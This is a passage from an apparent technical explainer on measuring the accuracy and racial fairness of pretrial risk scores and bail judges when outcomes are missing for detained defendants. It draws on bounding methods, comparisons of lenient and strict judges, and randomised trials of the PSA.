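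We can conclude more if we assume that detained people with the same flag have the same risk in both groups, within the ranges in the middle row. The gap then lies between −2.2 points and zero, so group 1's false positive rate is no higher than group 0's. But this assumption is hard to defend here, because if judges first detain the people who seem most dangerous and are right about them, the quarter they detain in group 0 will be riskier on average than the half they detain in group 1.

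### Limiting how much riskier detained people can be

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. In their notation D=1 means that the outcome is observed, as it is after release, so the formula below reverses their D. Let x stand for everything recorded about a person, including race and the flag, and let μ0(x) again be the rate of reoffending among released people with that record. The analyst chooses two numbers, Γ₁ and Γ₂, and assumes that

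Γ₁ × μ0(x) ≤ P(Y0=1 | D=1, X=x) ≤ Γ₂ × μ0(x).

The middle term is the unknown risk of detained people with record x. If Γ₂ is 1.5, they are at most 1.5 times as likely to reoffend as released people with the same record, and if Γ₁ is 1, they are at least as likely to. Setting both numbers to 1 brings back the assumption of no unmeasured confounding, and removing all limits gives the worst-case bounds. Varying assumptions to see how a conclusion changes is called sensitivity analysis.

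In the worked example, a risk of 85 percent for detained flagged people corresponds to a Γ₂ of about 1.21, and a risk of 35 percent for detained unflagged people corresponds to 1.75. Using 1.75 for everyone would give detained flagged people an impossible risk of 122 percent. The analyst would have to cap that risk at 100 percent or, as here, set different limits for different kinds of people, which the general version of the method allows.

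Once the limits are set, each person's risk on release has a range, and software searches those ranges for the highest and lowest values of the chosen measure. For an average error, each person contributes separately, so the individual extremes can be added up. A false positive rate is harder because the unknown risks affect both its numerator and denominator. Rambachan and colleagues showed that the search can be rewritten as a linear programme. They also derived the range for a difference between groups and adapted doubly robust estimation to these bounds.

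The researchers applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third led to a loan, and only those have a record of whether the applicant defaulted within five months. The researchers assumed that unfunded applicants were at least as risky as funded ones with the same features, so they set Γ₁ to 1. They then raised Γ₂ to see how their conclusions changed.

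- **Accuracy by income.** With Γ₂ at 1, a credit score's squared error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. The two ranges did not overlap until Γ₂ reached 1.69.
- **Ranking by income.** A common measure of how well a score ranks people runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. It was 0.616 for lower-income applicants and 0.603 for higher-income ones. With Γ₂ at only 1.25, the ranges were 0.581 to 0.654 and 0.567 to 0.653, so either group could have had the better ranking.
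- **Individual decisions.** The researchers compared an ordinary score with one built for the highest risks that a Γ₂ of 2 allows. If the bank funded only the third of applicants with the lowest predicted risk, switching scores would reverse its decision on 10.1 percent of all applications.

Rambachan and colleagues call 1.69 a breakdown value, the point at which equal accuracy for the two income groups becomes possible. Accuracy would be equal there only if hidden risk were as unfavourable as the limit allows, in opposite ways for the two groups. The true gap could well persist at a larger Γ₂. Hidden confounding would have to reach the breakdown value before someone could dismiss the finding, and readers can judge whether that is plausible.

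### Justifying a limit

The value of Γ₂ has to come from outside the data. Rambachan and colleagues prefer to limit outcomes because the limit most older methods require, on how hidden information affected past decisions, is hard to judge when many people made those decisions for their own reasons. A criminologist may have a better idea of how much riskier detained people are than of how much a bad impression in court raises the odds of detention.

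Analysts can use the recorded features to judge how much the unrecorded ones might matter. An analyst could leave prior missed court dates out of the data, match detained and released people on everything else, and then restore the missing feature to see how many times riskier the detained people look. If that ratio is 1.3, and demeanour is unlikely to matter more than a history of missing court, then 1.3 is a reasonable ceiling. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, made a comparison of this sort for the Covid-19 drug Paxlovid. They found racial inequity in who received it that hidden factors as strong as important recorded ones could not explain. The comparison is informal, since a hidden factor could be stronger than the recorded ones.

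Another option is a proxy, an outcome related to Y0 that can be observed for everyone. A lender can check whether someone it refused defaulted on a credit card. For detained defendants, an analyst might use arrests after the case ends, but time in jail could have changed their behaviour. Differences between judges can also provide limits when courts assign cases roughly at random.

A period without any detention can sometimes replace the limit. Byun and colleagues give the example of 100 patients, 90 of whom would die untreated, in a hospital that treats 50. Even if the hospital treated all 10 who would have survived anyway, it must have treated at least 40 of the other 90. The risk without treatment comes from patients who fell ill before the drug existed. The same arithmetic would bound the share of would-be reoffenders whom judges detain, whatever the judges knew, if a court had once released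 everyone facing a certain charge and the risk on release had not changed since. Doing the calculation separately for people with different records, then averaging the results, makes the bounds tighter.

### Modelling a hidden trait

*Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, Feller and colleagues, 2018) puts the hidden information into a statistical model. The paper studies cash bail, so here D=1 means that a judge set bail and D=0 means that the judge released the defendant without payment. Some defendants with D=1 pay and go free. The data covered 165,055 nonviolent cases from a large urban prosecutor's office between 2010 and 2015. Judges released 69 percent of defendants without payment, and 15 percent of those defendants missed a court date, compared with 9 percent of defendants with bail.

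The method has three steps:

1. From recorded features, estimate each defendant's chance of missing court under either decision, and the chance that a judge sets bail.
2. Give each defendant an unrecorded trait, such as demeanour, that raises all three chances by unknown amounts.
3. Draw many combinations of traits and amounts, favouring those that fit the data, and calculate the result for each.

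The spread of the results gives an interval. Instead of a limit like Γ₂, the analyst chooses the form of the model and the starting assumptions about the unknown amounts. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test these choices against the data.

They used the method to predict how many people would miss court if judges set bail only above some level of estimated risk. The standard estimate was below the interval for rules that released almost everyone, so it was probably too optimistic there, and above the interval for rules that set bail for almost everyone. The intervals were wider for rules that differed more from what judges already did. Even so, some rules would have released more people than the judges did, and fewer defendants would have missed court. The researchers did not study error rates by race, but these could be calculated from each draw, which fills in Y0 for everyone.

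The method was tested on synthetic cases with known outcomes, with most of the features hidden. Its 95 percent intervals contained the true result whether the remaining features were age alone, age and gender, or age, gender and previous missed court dates, and they narrowed as fewer features were hidden. An earlier method, from *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), varies the strength of a yes-or-no hidden trait over ranges the analyst chooses. On the same cases, its intervals often missed the true result and stayed about equally wide however much was hidden.

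These tests are encouraging, but Jung and colleagues' model assumes that a hidden trait that raises the chance of bail also raises the chance of missing court. Every draw therefore describes judges who read hidden risk correctly, at least on average. If most judges are more like the less skilled ones whom Angelova and colleagues describe, the interval could fall on the wrong side of the standard estimate. Jung and colleagues say the constraint makes estimation easier but is not strictly necessary, so an analyst could drop it.

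Hidden information can even reverse a ranking of risk. In an example from Jung and colleagues, judges see age and gender but the records contain only age:

| Defendants | Share of all | Decision | Chance of missing court if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 40% | Bail | 20% |
| Young women | 10% | Release | 5% |
| Older men and women | 50% | Release | 10% |

Among released people, 5 percent of young defendants and 10 percent of older ones miss court, so young people look safer. If judges released everyone, 17 percent of young defendants would miss court. The order reverses because risk varies far more among young defendants than among older ones. Jung and colleagues proved that groups rank the same among released people as among all defendants if risk varies equally within each group, follows a bell curve on a suitable scale, and judges release everyone below a single threshold of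 true risk. In their synthetic cases, rules built only from released people's outcomes did almost as well as rules built from everyone's.

A court that wants to release the safest 80 percent of defendants needs only a reliable ranking. Comparing counterfactual error rates between groups also requires knowing how many people in each group would reoffend.

### Five treatments of missing labels in Pennsylvania

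Steging and Zbiegień set aside 18,147 of their 90,732 Pennsylvania cases for testing, then trained three types of model on the rest: logistic regression, and two methods that combine many decision trees, random forests and XGBoost. They trained each with five treatments of the missing labels:

- keeping the recorded outcome
- relabelling every detained person as someone who would fail to appear
- leaving detained people out
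- leaving them out and giving more weight to released people who resemble them
- copying the outcomes of the 52 most similar released people.

Keeping the labels, relabelling them and copying them from similar people produced clearly different distributions of predicted risk. These shifts were larger than those from changing the type of model, but the paper does not give their size. The choice of label treatment also changed which features the XGBoost models relied on. Nine features were in the top 15 under all five treatments, and another 12 were there under three or fewer.

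Accuracy on released people could not show which treatment was best. All 15 combinations scored between 9.8 and 11.5 for cases with known outcomes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect prediction. Models that were almost equally accurate on these cases still gave different predictions.

Leaving detained people out gave nearly the same predictions as weighting for them. The weights depend only on recorded features, which the models already use, so both methods can miss the same unrecorded information. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that detained people resemble released ones.

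Steging and Zbiegień suggest that keeping the labels and relabelling all detained people as failures could serve as lower and upper bounds in a sensitivity test. These bounds hold for the overall failure rate but not for a score's error rates. In the worked example, the false positive rate is 12.2 percent if all detained people would have reoffended and 34.6 percent if none would have. The worst-case range is wider, from 10.9 to 37.6 percent, because the extremes occur when all detained people in one group, flagged or unflagged, would have reoffended and none in the other would have.

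### Fairness measures that need no outcomes

Some fairness measures depend less on missing outcomes than others. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examined 14 standard datasets, 85 percent of which had outcomes or cases from only part of the relevant population. They calculated how far each fairness measure could move if the data had limited amounts of this problem and two others. Minor problems were often enough to make a measure uninformative. Measures based on precision were the most fragile. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, was the most robust. It requires the score to flag the same share of every group.

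*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that analysts can estimate statistical parity directly when outcomes are missing. They can do so because the measure barely involves outcomes. A court knows the race of everyone it assessed, including the people it detained, and whether the score flagged them.

Statistical parity doesn't measure whether the flags are right. A score could satisfy it by flagging likely reoffenders in one group and people chosen at random in another. When groups would reoffend at different rates if released, even a perfectly accurate score would violate it. Statistical parity is therefore more useful alongside a measure of accuracy.

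### Proving that a better algorithm exists

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) combine the two. They measure accuracy by the share of each group that an algorithm misclassifies, and fairness by the gap between the shares of each group that it flags. An algorithm is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no alternative can lower one of these three quantities without raising another. Whether an algorithm is on the frontier matters for disparate impact claims, which can depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

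Missing outcomes make it hard to tell whether an existing algorithm is on the frontier, because they affect the error rates of both the algorithm and every alternative. Liu, Molinari and Velez found that it is enough to check the case where the existing algorithm is right about every detained person, so that everyone it flagged would reoffend and everyone else would not. This case favours the existing algorithm as much as possible, because an alternative counts as wrong wherever the two disagree about a detained person. An alternative that outperforms the existing algorithm in this case would therefore outperform it however the missing outcomes were filled in.

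Suppose a score flags 100 people of a certain kind in each of two groups of 1,000. In each group, judges detained 20 of the 100 and released 80, of whom 20 had a new arrest and 60 did not. An alternative score removes these flags and changes nothing else. The existing score is wrong about the 60 released people with no new arrest. The alternative is wrong about the 20 with a new arrest and, at worst, all 20 detained people. It therefore makes at least 20 fewer mistakes in each group, which lowers the error rate by at least 2 percentage points, whatever the detained people would have done if released. Both groups lose the same number of flags, so the gap in flags stays the same.

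The proof depends on judges having released most of these people. If they had detained 60 of the 100 and released 40, of whom 10 had a new arrest and 30 did not, then in the worst case the existing score would be wrong about 30 people and the alternative about 70. Removing flags from one kind of person provably reduces errors only if more than half of them were released and had no new arrest, and adding flags does so only if more than half were released and had one. In a court that detains most high-risk defendants, the records may never show that a high-risk flag was a mistake.

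Liu, Molinari and Velez proved a general version for algorithms that give yes-or-no flags. Among other conditions, it requires every kind of person in the data to include members of both groups and some released people with each outcome. If no alternative does better under the favourable assumption, the data can't rule out that the existing algorithm is on the frontier. If one does, they show how to construct a single alternative that doesn't use race as an input and reduces errors in both groups, whatever the missing outcomes are, without widening the gap in flags. No other algorithm with at least as small a gap can guarantee a larger improvement for the group that gains less.

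Statistical parity does not depend on the missing outcomes, so they affect only the two error rates. With counterfactual equalised odds, they would affect both accuracy and fairness, and the assumption about them that makes an alternative score look least accurate might not be the one that makes it look least fair. The result is unusually secure because it holds whatever the judges knew, but a score that passes could still wrongly flag one group more often than the other. The October 2026 draft does not apply the method to real data, so nobody yet knows how often court records would be informative enough for such a proof.

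## Evidence from judges who release at different rates

Suppose a rota decides which of two judges hears each case, so their caseloads are alike. One judge releases 60 percent of defendants and the other 85 percent. At least a quarter of the lenient judge's defendants are therefore released but would have been detained by the strict judge. The court records what these people did after release, so researchers can learn about Y0 for some of the people a strict judge would detain, without knowing what either judge noticed at the hearing.

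This natural experiment depends on two conditions:

- **Random assignment:** which judge hears a case is unrelated to the defendant's race, record and Y0.
- **Exclusion:** the judge affects whether the defendant misses court or is arrested again only through the decision to release or detain.

### How New York City assigns bail judges

Much of the research uses arraignments in New York City between 2008 and 2013. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) describes how the city assigned judges. In each of five county courthouses, a supervising judge scheduled bail judges for day and night shifts, and a coordinator spread cases evenly across the open courtrooms. Most people came to court shortly after arrest, so police and lawyers could hardly predict which judge would hear a case. But judges could ask for particular days or shifts, so assignment was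 close to random only among cases in the same courtroom and shift, on the same weekday of the same month. The paper adjusts its comparisons for these differences in courtroom and time.

The sample had 595,186 cases and 268 judges. If cases were assigned to judges at random, lenient and strict judges should have had similar defendants. Most differences were small and not statistically significant. A joint test of all the characteristics gave a p-value of 0.30 for white defendants and 0.10 for Black defendants. Values below 0.05 usually count as evidence against random assignment, and the value for Black defendants is only slightly above that threshold.

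Nobody can test the exclusion condition directly. Arnold and colleagues consider it reasonable because bail judges make only one decision and other judges handle the trial and sentence. A judge might still influence released people by setting a higher bail, which gives them more to lose, but two earlier studies of a similar setting found no separate effect of the bail amount.

### Contraction: adding detentions to a lenient judge's decisions

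Lakkaraju and co-authors proposed a method called contraction in the 2017 paper that introduced the term "selective labels". Suppose three judges each hear 1,000 comparable defendants. Misconduct here means a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends.

| Judge | Released | Released people with misconduct | Misconduct rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 600 | 90 | 15% |
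| Middle | 750 | 135 | 18% |
| Lenient | 850 | 170 | 20% |

An algorithm can be compared with the middle judge using only recorded outcomes. The algorithm starts with the 850 people the lenient judge released and detains the 100 it rates as riskiest. If 50 of those 100 had misconduct, the remaining 750 people include 120 with misconduct, or 16 percent. The middle judge also released 750 people, and 135 of them had misconduct, so the algorithm did better at the same release rate.

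Contraction requires almost no assumptions beyond the two conditions, but it can only add detentions to the lenient judge's. The 150 people that judge detained stay detained, so the method can't show what would happen if a court released them. It also can't give a counterfactual false positive rate, because that rate covers everyone with Y0=0, including any among those 150. If the lenient judge used something in the hearing to identify dangerous people, the algorithm's results benefit from that judgement.

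Kleinberg and colleagues used contraction in their New York City study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, starting from the most lenient fifth of judges. They found that an algorithm could match the results of stricter judges while detaining fewer additional people. Their best-known figures come from a broader simulation in which the algorithm re-ranked all defendants. The algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without changing the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for its main outcome, failure to appear.

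That simulation estimated detained people's outcomes from those of released people with the same recorded features, so it assumed there was no unmeasured confounding. Contraction avoids this assumption, so it is a useful check on whether the algorithm ranks people better than judges do, but it does not confirm the exact size of the simulated gains.

### Extending the pattern to a judge who releases everyone

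To estimate the risk of the 150 people whom even the lenient judge detained, researchers have to assume how misconduct changes with the release rate. In the example, the misconduct rate among released people is 15 percent at a release rate of 60 percent, 18 percent at 75 percent, and 20 percent at 85 percent. It rises by one point for every five-point increase in the release rate. If this pattern continues, a judge who released everyone would see a misconduct rate of 23 percent.

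If everyone were released, the misconduct rate would be P(Y0=1), the average risk in the whole population. The line therefore implies that 230 of every 1,000 defendants would have misconduct if released. The lenient judge's released group contains 170 of them, which leaves 60 among the 150 detained people, or 40 percent. That is plausible because the rate was already rising as judges released more people. Moving from the strict judge to the middle one added 45 cases among 150 people, or 30 percent, and moving from the middle judge to the lenient one added 35 cases among 100 people, or 35 percent.

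Arnold and colleagues drew such lines separately for white and Black defendants. Their preferred version, a local linear fit, relies mainly on the most lenient judges. It put average risk at 34.6 percent for white defendants and 43.6 percent for Black defendants.

### Release rates among people with the same Y0

Average risk is the only missing number a researcher needs to work out how often judges release people with the same Y0. Write r for the share of a group that a judge releases, m for the misconduct rate among those released, and μ for the group's average risk. Under random assignment,

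P(D=0 | Y0=0) = r(1−m) / (1−μ)

P(D=0 | Y0=1) = rm / μ.

(Arnold and colleagues write D=1 for release, so their notation is reversed.) The middle judge in the example released 615 of an estimated 770 people who would have had no misconduct, or 80 percent. The same judge released 135 of the 230 people who would have had misconduct, or 59 percent.

The next table applies the formulas to the New York City figures before any adjustment for courtroom and time.

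| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 76.7% | 69.5% |
| Misconduct among released people | 26.6% | 33.2% |
| Estimated average risk | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Released, among people with Y0=0 | 86% | 82% |
| Released, among people with Y0=1 | 59% | 53% |

Judges released white defendants more often in both of the last two rows. Weighting the two gaps by how common each type of person is gives an average of about 4.7 percentage points. After adjusting for courtroom and time, Arnold and colleagues estimate the average at 4.2 points, which is 62 percent of the adjusted 6.8-point gap in release rates. They attribute the remaining 2.6 points to the difference in average risk. Judges would have had to release about 2,609 more Black defendants a year, or detain that many more white defendants, to close the 4.2-point gap.

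An estimated 87 percent of judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants with the same Y0, and judges who had large gaps in their earlier cases tended to have large gaps in later ones. The "white" group includes Hispanic white defendants. When Arnold and colleagues compared non-Hispanic white defendants with members of racial and ethnic minorities, the gap grew to 11.2 points.

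Like Grossman and colleagues, they did not adjust the main estimate for charges or criminal history, because doing so can hide a disparity that works through those features. Adjusting for them reduced the estimate from 4.2 points to about 3.5.

### How much depends on the fitted curve

No judge in New York released everyone, so the estimates of average risk depend on the shape of the curve beyond the most lenient judges. Arnold and colleagues tried three shapes:

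| Curve | Average risk, white | Average risk, Black | Release gap at the same Y0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points |
| Quadratic | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points |
| Local linear | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points |

The main estimate uses the local linear fit, which gives the smallest disparity. For that disparity to disappear with white risk at 34.6 percent, Black risk would have to be 51.6 percent, a gap of 17 percentage points instead of the estimated 9.

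The researchers also tested the extrapolation on a quantity they could calculate for every defendant, the risk predicted from recorded features. They extrapolated the average prediction from released people and compared the result with the true average across all defendants. The true average fell inside the 95 percent interval for Black defendants and just outside it for white defendants. This supports the shape of the curve as far as recorded features go. But the curve for actual misconduct also depends on what judges learn at the hearing, so it could bend differently near a release rate of 100 percent.

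Researchers can also use worst-case bounds, which don't require choosing a curve. Arnold and colleagues used judges who released 90 percent of defendants, assumed nothing about the other 10 percent, and put the release gap at between 4 and 7 points. With judges who released 80 percent, the range was 2 to 9 points. Both ranges exclude zero, so the finding of a disparity does not depend on the fitted curve.

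When Arnold and colleagues allowed for each judge's behaviour to change more flexibly over time, the estimated gap stayed about the same, but its margin of error grew enough that they could no longer rule out a gap of zero.

### Judges who differ in skill

In New York, judges with similar release rates had noticeably different misconduct rates among the people they released. If every judge ranked defendants in the same order and differed only in how many they released, all judges would lie on one curve relating release rates to misconduct rates. Formal tests rejected a common ranking for both racial groups, which fits the wide differences in skill that Angelova and colleagues found elsewhere.

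Many older methods for studying randomly assigned judges assume that all judges rank defendants in the same order, but this extrapolation does not. In Arnold and colleagues' simple model, a straight line still gives the right average if judges' skill is unrelated to their leniency. A quadratic curve also works if average skill rises or falls steadily with leniency.

This method can mislead if the most lenient judges are unusually good or bad at spotting risk. Suppose the lenient judge in the example is better at it than the others, so that misconduct among the 850 people released is 19 percent instead of 20. The population's average risk is still 23 percent, but a line through the middle and lenient judges now gives an estimate of 20.5 percent. If this happened for one racial group and not the other, it would distort the comparison between them.

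Arnold and colleagues also fitted a model in which each judge sees a noisy signal of Y0, and judges differ in both the precision of their signals and their standards for release. The model gave average risks of 39.1 percent for white defendants and 44.1 percent for Black defendants, and a release gap of 4.7 points. The release gap is more dependable than the estimate of white risk, because across all four methods the gap stays between 4.2 and 5.4 points while estimated white risk ranges from 31.9 to 39.1 percent.

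The model assumes that the noise follows a bell curve, and its main version also assumes that a judge's precision is unrelated to how strong a signal of risk the judge requires before detaining someone. Allowing the two to be related gave similar but much less precise estimates.

The model also provides a possible explanation for the disparity. Among defendants whom judges were only just willing to release, an estimated 65.1 percent of white defendants and 57.6 percent of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. Judges therefore seem to have tolerated more risk from white defendants. They also seem to have judged risk less precisely for Black defendants. This reduced the disparity, because a judge with less precise information about a defendant relies more on the group's average risk, which was low enough for release.

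### Counterfactual error rates for an algorithm

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, extended the method from judges to risk scores. This requires one more number for each group, P(S=0, Y0=1 | A=a), the share of people whom the score does not flag but who would commit misconduct if released. Researchers can calculate this share among each judge's released defendants and extrapolate to a release rate of 100 percent, as they do for average risk. Dividing the result by average risk gives the counterfactual false negative rate.

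Arnold and colleagues trained an algorithm on released defendants in New York, using charges and criminal history but not race, ethnicity or gender. They set its cut-off so that it recommended releasing 73 percent of defendants, the same share the judges released. The extrapolated share who were recommended for release and would commit pretrial misconduct if released was 22.6 percent for white defendants and 21.3 percent for Black defendants. Dividing these shares by the groups' average risks of 34.6 and 43.6 percent gives counterfactual false negative rates of about 65 percent for white defendants and 49 percent for Black defendants. The overall recommendation rates imply counterfactual false positive rates of about 15 percent for white defendants and 17 percent for Black defendants.

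Averaged over defendants who would and would not commit misconduct if released, the algorithm recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same Y0. About four-fifths of this gap comes from false negatives: among defendants who would commit misconduct, the algorithm recommended release much more often for white defendants than for Black defendants. This difference was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference in false positives was not. These data therefore give little evidence that the algorithm wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white defendants, which was ProPublica's main complaint about COMPAS.

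A simpler score, modelled on a widely used pretrial tool, had a gap of 6.7 points, so the disparity did not come from the algorithm's complexity.

Arnold and colleagues also recalculated the 7.9-point gap using only released people, as an analyst who ignored selective labels would. The estimate was 1.2 points lower, a difference on the border of statistical significance. Ignoring the missing outcomes would have changed the New York estimate only modestly, but the change may be larger in courts that detain more people or follow a score more closely.

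The algorithm's gap was larger than the judges' 4.2 points, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues had found that an algorithm could reduce racial disparities in the same city. The findings are compatible because Kleinberg and colleagues measured the racial make-up of the people jailed, and a rule can reduce disparities in who is jailed while treating people with the same Y0 less equally.

### Removing disparities from a score's inputs

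The extrapolated averages can also help build a new score. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) studies scores that add up weighted inputs, as the PSA does. Suppose that among people with the same Y0, 30 percent of white defendants and 40 percent of Black defendants have a prior felony conviction, and a conviction adds 5 points to the score. This input then raises the average score of Black defendants by 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 points compared with white defendants with the same Y0.

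In general, let Γₖ be the difference between groups in input k among people with the same Y0, and let βₖ be the weight of that input. The average difference in scores at the same Y0 is

Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … + Γₖβₖ.

To remove it, the developer replaces each input Xₖ with Xₖ − ΓₖA, where A=1 for Black defendants, and then fits new weights. In the example, a Black defendant's entry for a felony conviction changes from 1 to 0.9, or from 0 to −0.1. Any weighted sum of the adjusted inputs has the same average in both groups among defendants with the same Y0.

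The subtraction resembles X − 2A, which satisfies Kusner's criterion, but it removes the difference that remains among people with the same Y0 rather than whatever race caused. It requires only averages that researchers can extrapolate across judges, not the causal model that Kusner's method needs.

Arnold and colleagues applied this method to 12 inputs common in pretrial scores. A conventional score, fitted to released defendants, rated Black defendants 2.5 percentage points riskier on average than white defendants with the same Y0. The adjusted score removed this difference and had 12.1 percent less squared error. They describe such an improvement in both fairness and accuracy as rare.

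The two benefits came from separate steps, however. Correcting the conventional score for selective labels, without adjusting any inputs, cut the error by about 12.5 percent and hardly changed the racial gap. Adjusting the inputs then removed the gap but lost a little of the gain in accuracy. The researchers had to calculate the errors from extrapolated averages, so the size of the accuracy gain depends on the same curves as the scores. Removing the gap may depend less on those curves. When Arnold and colleagues built the adjusted score from released defendants alone, without correcting for selective labels, the remaining disparity was small and statistically insignificant.

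Groups with equal average scores can still have different error rates at a particular cut-off, though the adjusted score had relatively small gaps when the researchers turned it into recommendations. Because the adjustment uses each defendant's race, it could expose a court to a claim of intentional discrimination, known as disparate treatment, but leaving the score unadjusted could expose the court to a claim of disparate impact.

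### Testing judges for systematic prediction mistakes

The economist Ashesh Rambachan asked in 2024 whether judges' decisions could be consistent with accurate predictions. Whatever private information a judge has, and however strict or lenient they are, a judge who predicts accurately and detains everyone above some level of risk must, on average, release safer people than they detain. A judge who does the opposite is making mistakes or has a goal other than preventing misconduct.

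The share of detained defendants who would have committed misconduct if released is unknown, but cases from more lenient judges put an upper limit on it. Suppose a judge sees 100 young defendants with no missed court dates, releases 60 and detains 40. Six of the 60 commit misconduct. More lenient judges release 95 of every 100 comparable defendants, and 15 of the 95 commit misconduct. Even if the other five would all have done so too, the total would be 20 in 100. Subtracting the six whom the first judge released leaves at most 14 of the 40 detained defendants, or 35 percent, who would have committed misconduct.

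Suppose the same judge also releases some older defendants with several missed court dates, 40 percent of whom commit misconduct. The judge has then released people with an average risk of 40 percent and detained people with an average risk of at most 35 percent. Whatever private information the judge has, these decisions are inconsistent with accurate predictions and a single cut-off.

Rambachan applied such a test to New York City judges and estimated that "at least 20%" of them make systematic prediction mistakes, as Courthouse News reported. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) examined the same question for failure to appear, the risk that New York judges have to predict.

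The test does not require extending a curve beyond the most lenient judge's release rate or assuming that judges are equally skilled, but the researcher has to specify which characteristics may legitimately change a judge's cut-off. If the judge in the example considers jail more harmful to older people, a higher cut-off for them could explain the decisions without any mistake in predicting risk, so the test should compare only people of similar age. The 20 percent is also a minimum, because a judge who predicts badly can still pass if colleagues' release rates are too low to set a tight limit on the risk of the people that judge detained.

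## Evidence from trials that randomise the score

Researchers who compare strict and lenient judges have to assume that the court's rota assigns cases to judges as if at random. A court can also run an experiment by showing judges the score in a random half of cases. The two groups of defendants are then alike on average, including in what they would do if released. Courts in Wisconsin and Utah have run such trials with the PSA.

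### The Dane County and Utah trials

The Wisconsin trial took place in Dane County. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe it as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. A court employee numbered cases as they arrived. In even-numbered cases, staff gave the judge a printout with the PSA scores, the local recommendation and the criminal history they were based on, and in odd-numbered cases the judge decided without it. Only that employee knew the pending numbers, so prosecutors could not steer cases into one group.

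At a live hearing, the judge chose between a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court without payment, and cash bail. The judge always had a police affidavit and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family, but the dataset contains neither. Cases entered the trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published interim results cover only cases from the first 12 months, about 40 percent of the total, with 12 months of follow-up for each. The researchers kept only each person's first case, which left 1,891 cases.

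The Utah trial covered 9,855 first arrests in Davis, Utah, Weber and Morgan counties. Imai and colleagues randomised defendants instead of cases, so a person arrested twice stayed in the same group. Judges decided from paper files containing the charges, an affidavit of a paragraph or two, and the results of any criminal-history search they chose to run. Nobody spoke for the defence or the prosecution. The trial left out people with out-of-state records that Utah's software could not read. Its main measure of reoffending was a new arrest or citation within two years for an offence that can lead to jail.

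In both trials, D=1 means that the judge set cash bail, not that the person was detained. Some people pay bail and go home, while some people with a signature bond stay in jail because immigration officers or another court want them held. Y0 is therefore what a person would do if the judge required no payment. A false positive, called unnecessary bail below, is cash bail set for someone who would not have reoffended without it.

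### How far judges followed the recommendation

The next table compares judges' decisions with the PSA's recommendations. The Dane County figures come from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed a slightly updated version of the data. Every figure is a share of all cases in that arm of the trial. In the Utah recommendations, "bail" means anything other than release without payment.

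| Judge's decision and PSA recommendation | Dane County: without PSA | Dane County: with PSA | Utah: without PSA | Utah: with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both release | 54.1% | 57.3% | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Both bail | 15.8% | 18.2% | 29.0% | 30.3% |
| Judge releases, PSA recommends bail | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Judge sets bail, PSA recommends release | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |

The 52.7 and 46.1 percent in the last row are shares of all Utah cases. Among the cases where the PSA recommended release, Utah judges set bail about 80 percent of the time without the PSA and 72 percent of the time with it.

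The PSA recommended bail in roughly 35 percent of cases in both places, but without it the Dane County judge set bail in 25 percent of cases and Utah judges in 82 percent. Seeing the recommendation raised judges' rate of agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points in Dane County and about 6 points in Utah. This led to more releases in Utah, but in Dane County the changes cancelled out, and the judge released 705 people in each arm.

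### Gender and race in Dane County

In their Dane County study, Imai and colleagues found that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. Their counts give the share of each group that received a signature bond:

| Group | Without PSA | With PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Men | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| Non-white defendants | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| White defendants | 76.6% | 75.0% |

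Each of these changes is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers then compared people who would behave in the same way under each decision, and found suggestive evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards high-risk men. The PSA therefore appeared to widen an existing gender gap, but it had no substantial effect on racial differences.

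This comparison sorts people by how they would behave, which randomisation alone does not make possible, so the researchers also assumed no unmeasured confounding. That assumption is doubtful because the affidavits and courtroom statements are missing, so the researchers tested how the results would change if it failed.

### Why randomising the score helps

The overall effect of the PSA on errors does not need that assumption. Let Z=1 if the judge sees the PSA and Z=0 if not. Everyone who would not reoffend if released either gets released or gets bail, so

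P(Y0=0) = P(D=0, Y0=0) + P(D=1, Y0=0).

The last term is the share of all defendants who receive unnecessary bail. For released people Y0 is the recorded outcome Y, so the equation becomes

P(D=1, Y0=0) = P(Y0=0) − P(D=0, Y=0).

In words, unnecessary bail equals the share of people who would not reoffend minus the share whom the judge released and who had no new arrest. Nobody knows P(Y0=0), but randomisation makes it the same in both arms, apart from chance. It disappears when one arm's equation is subtracted from the other's:

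change in unnecessary bail = P(D=0, Y=0 | Z=0) − P(D=0, Y=0 | Z=1).

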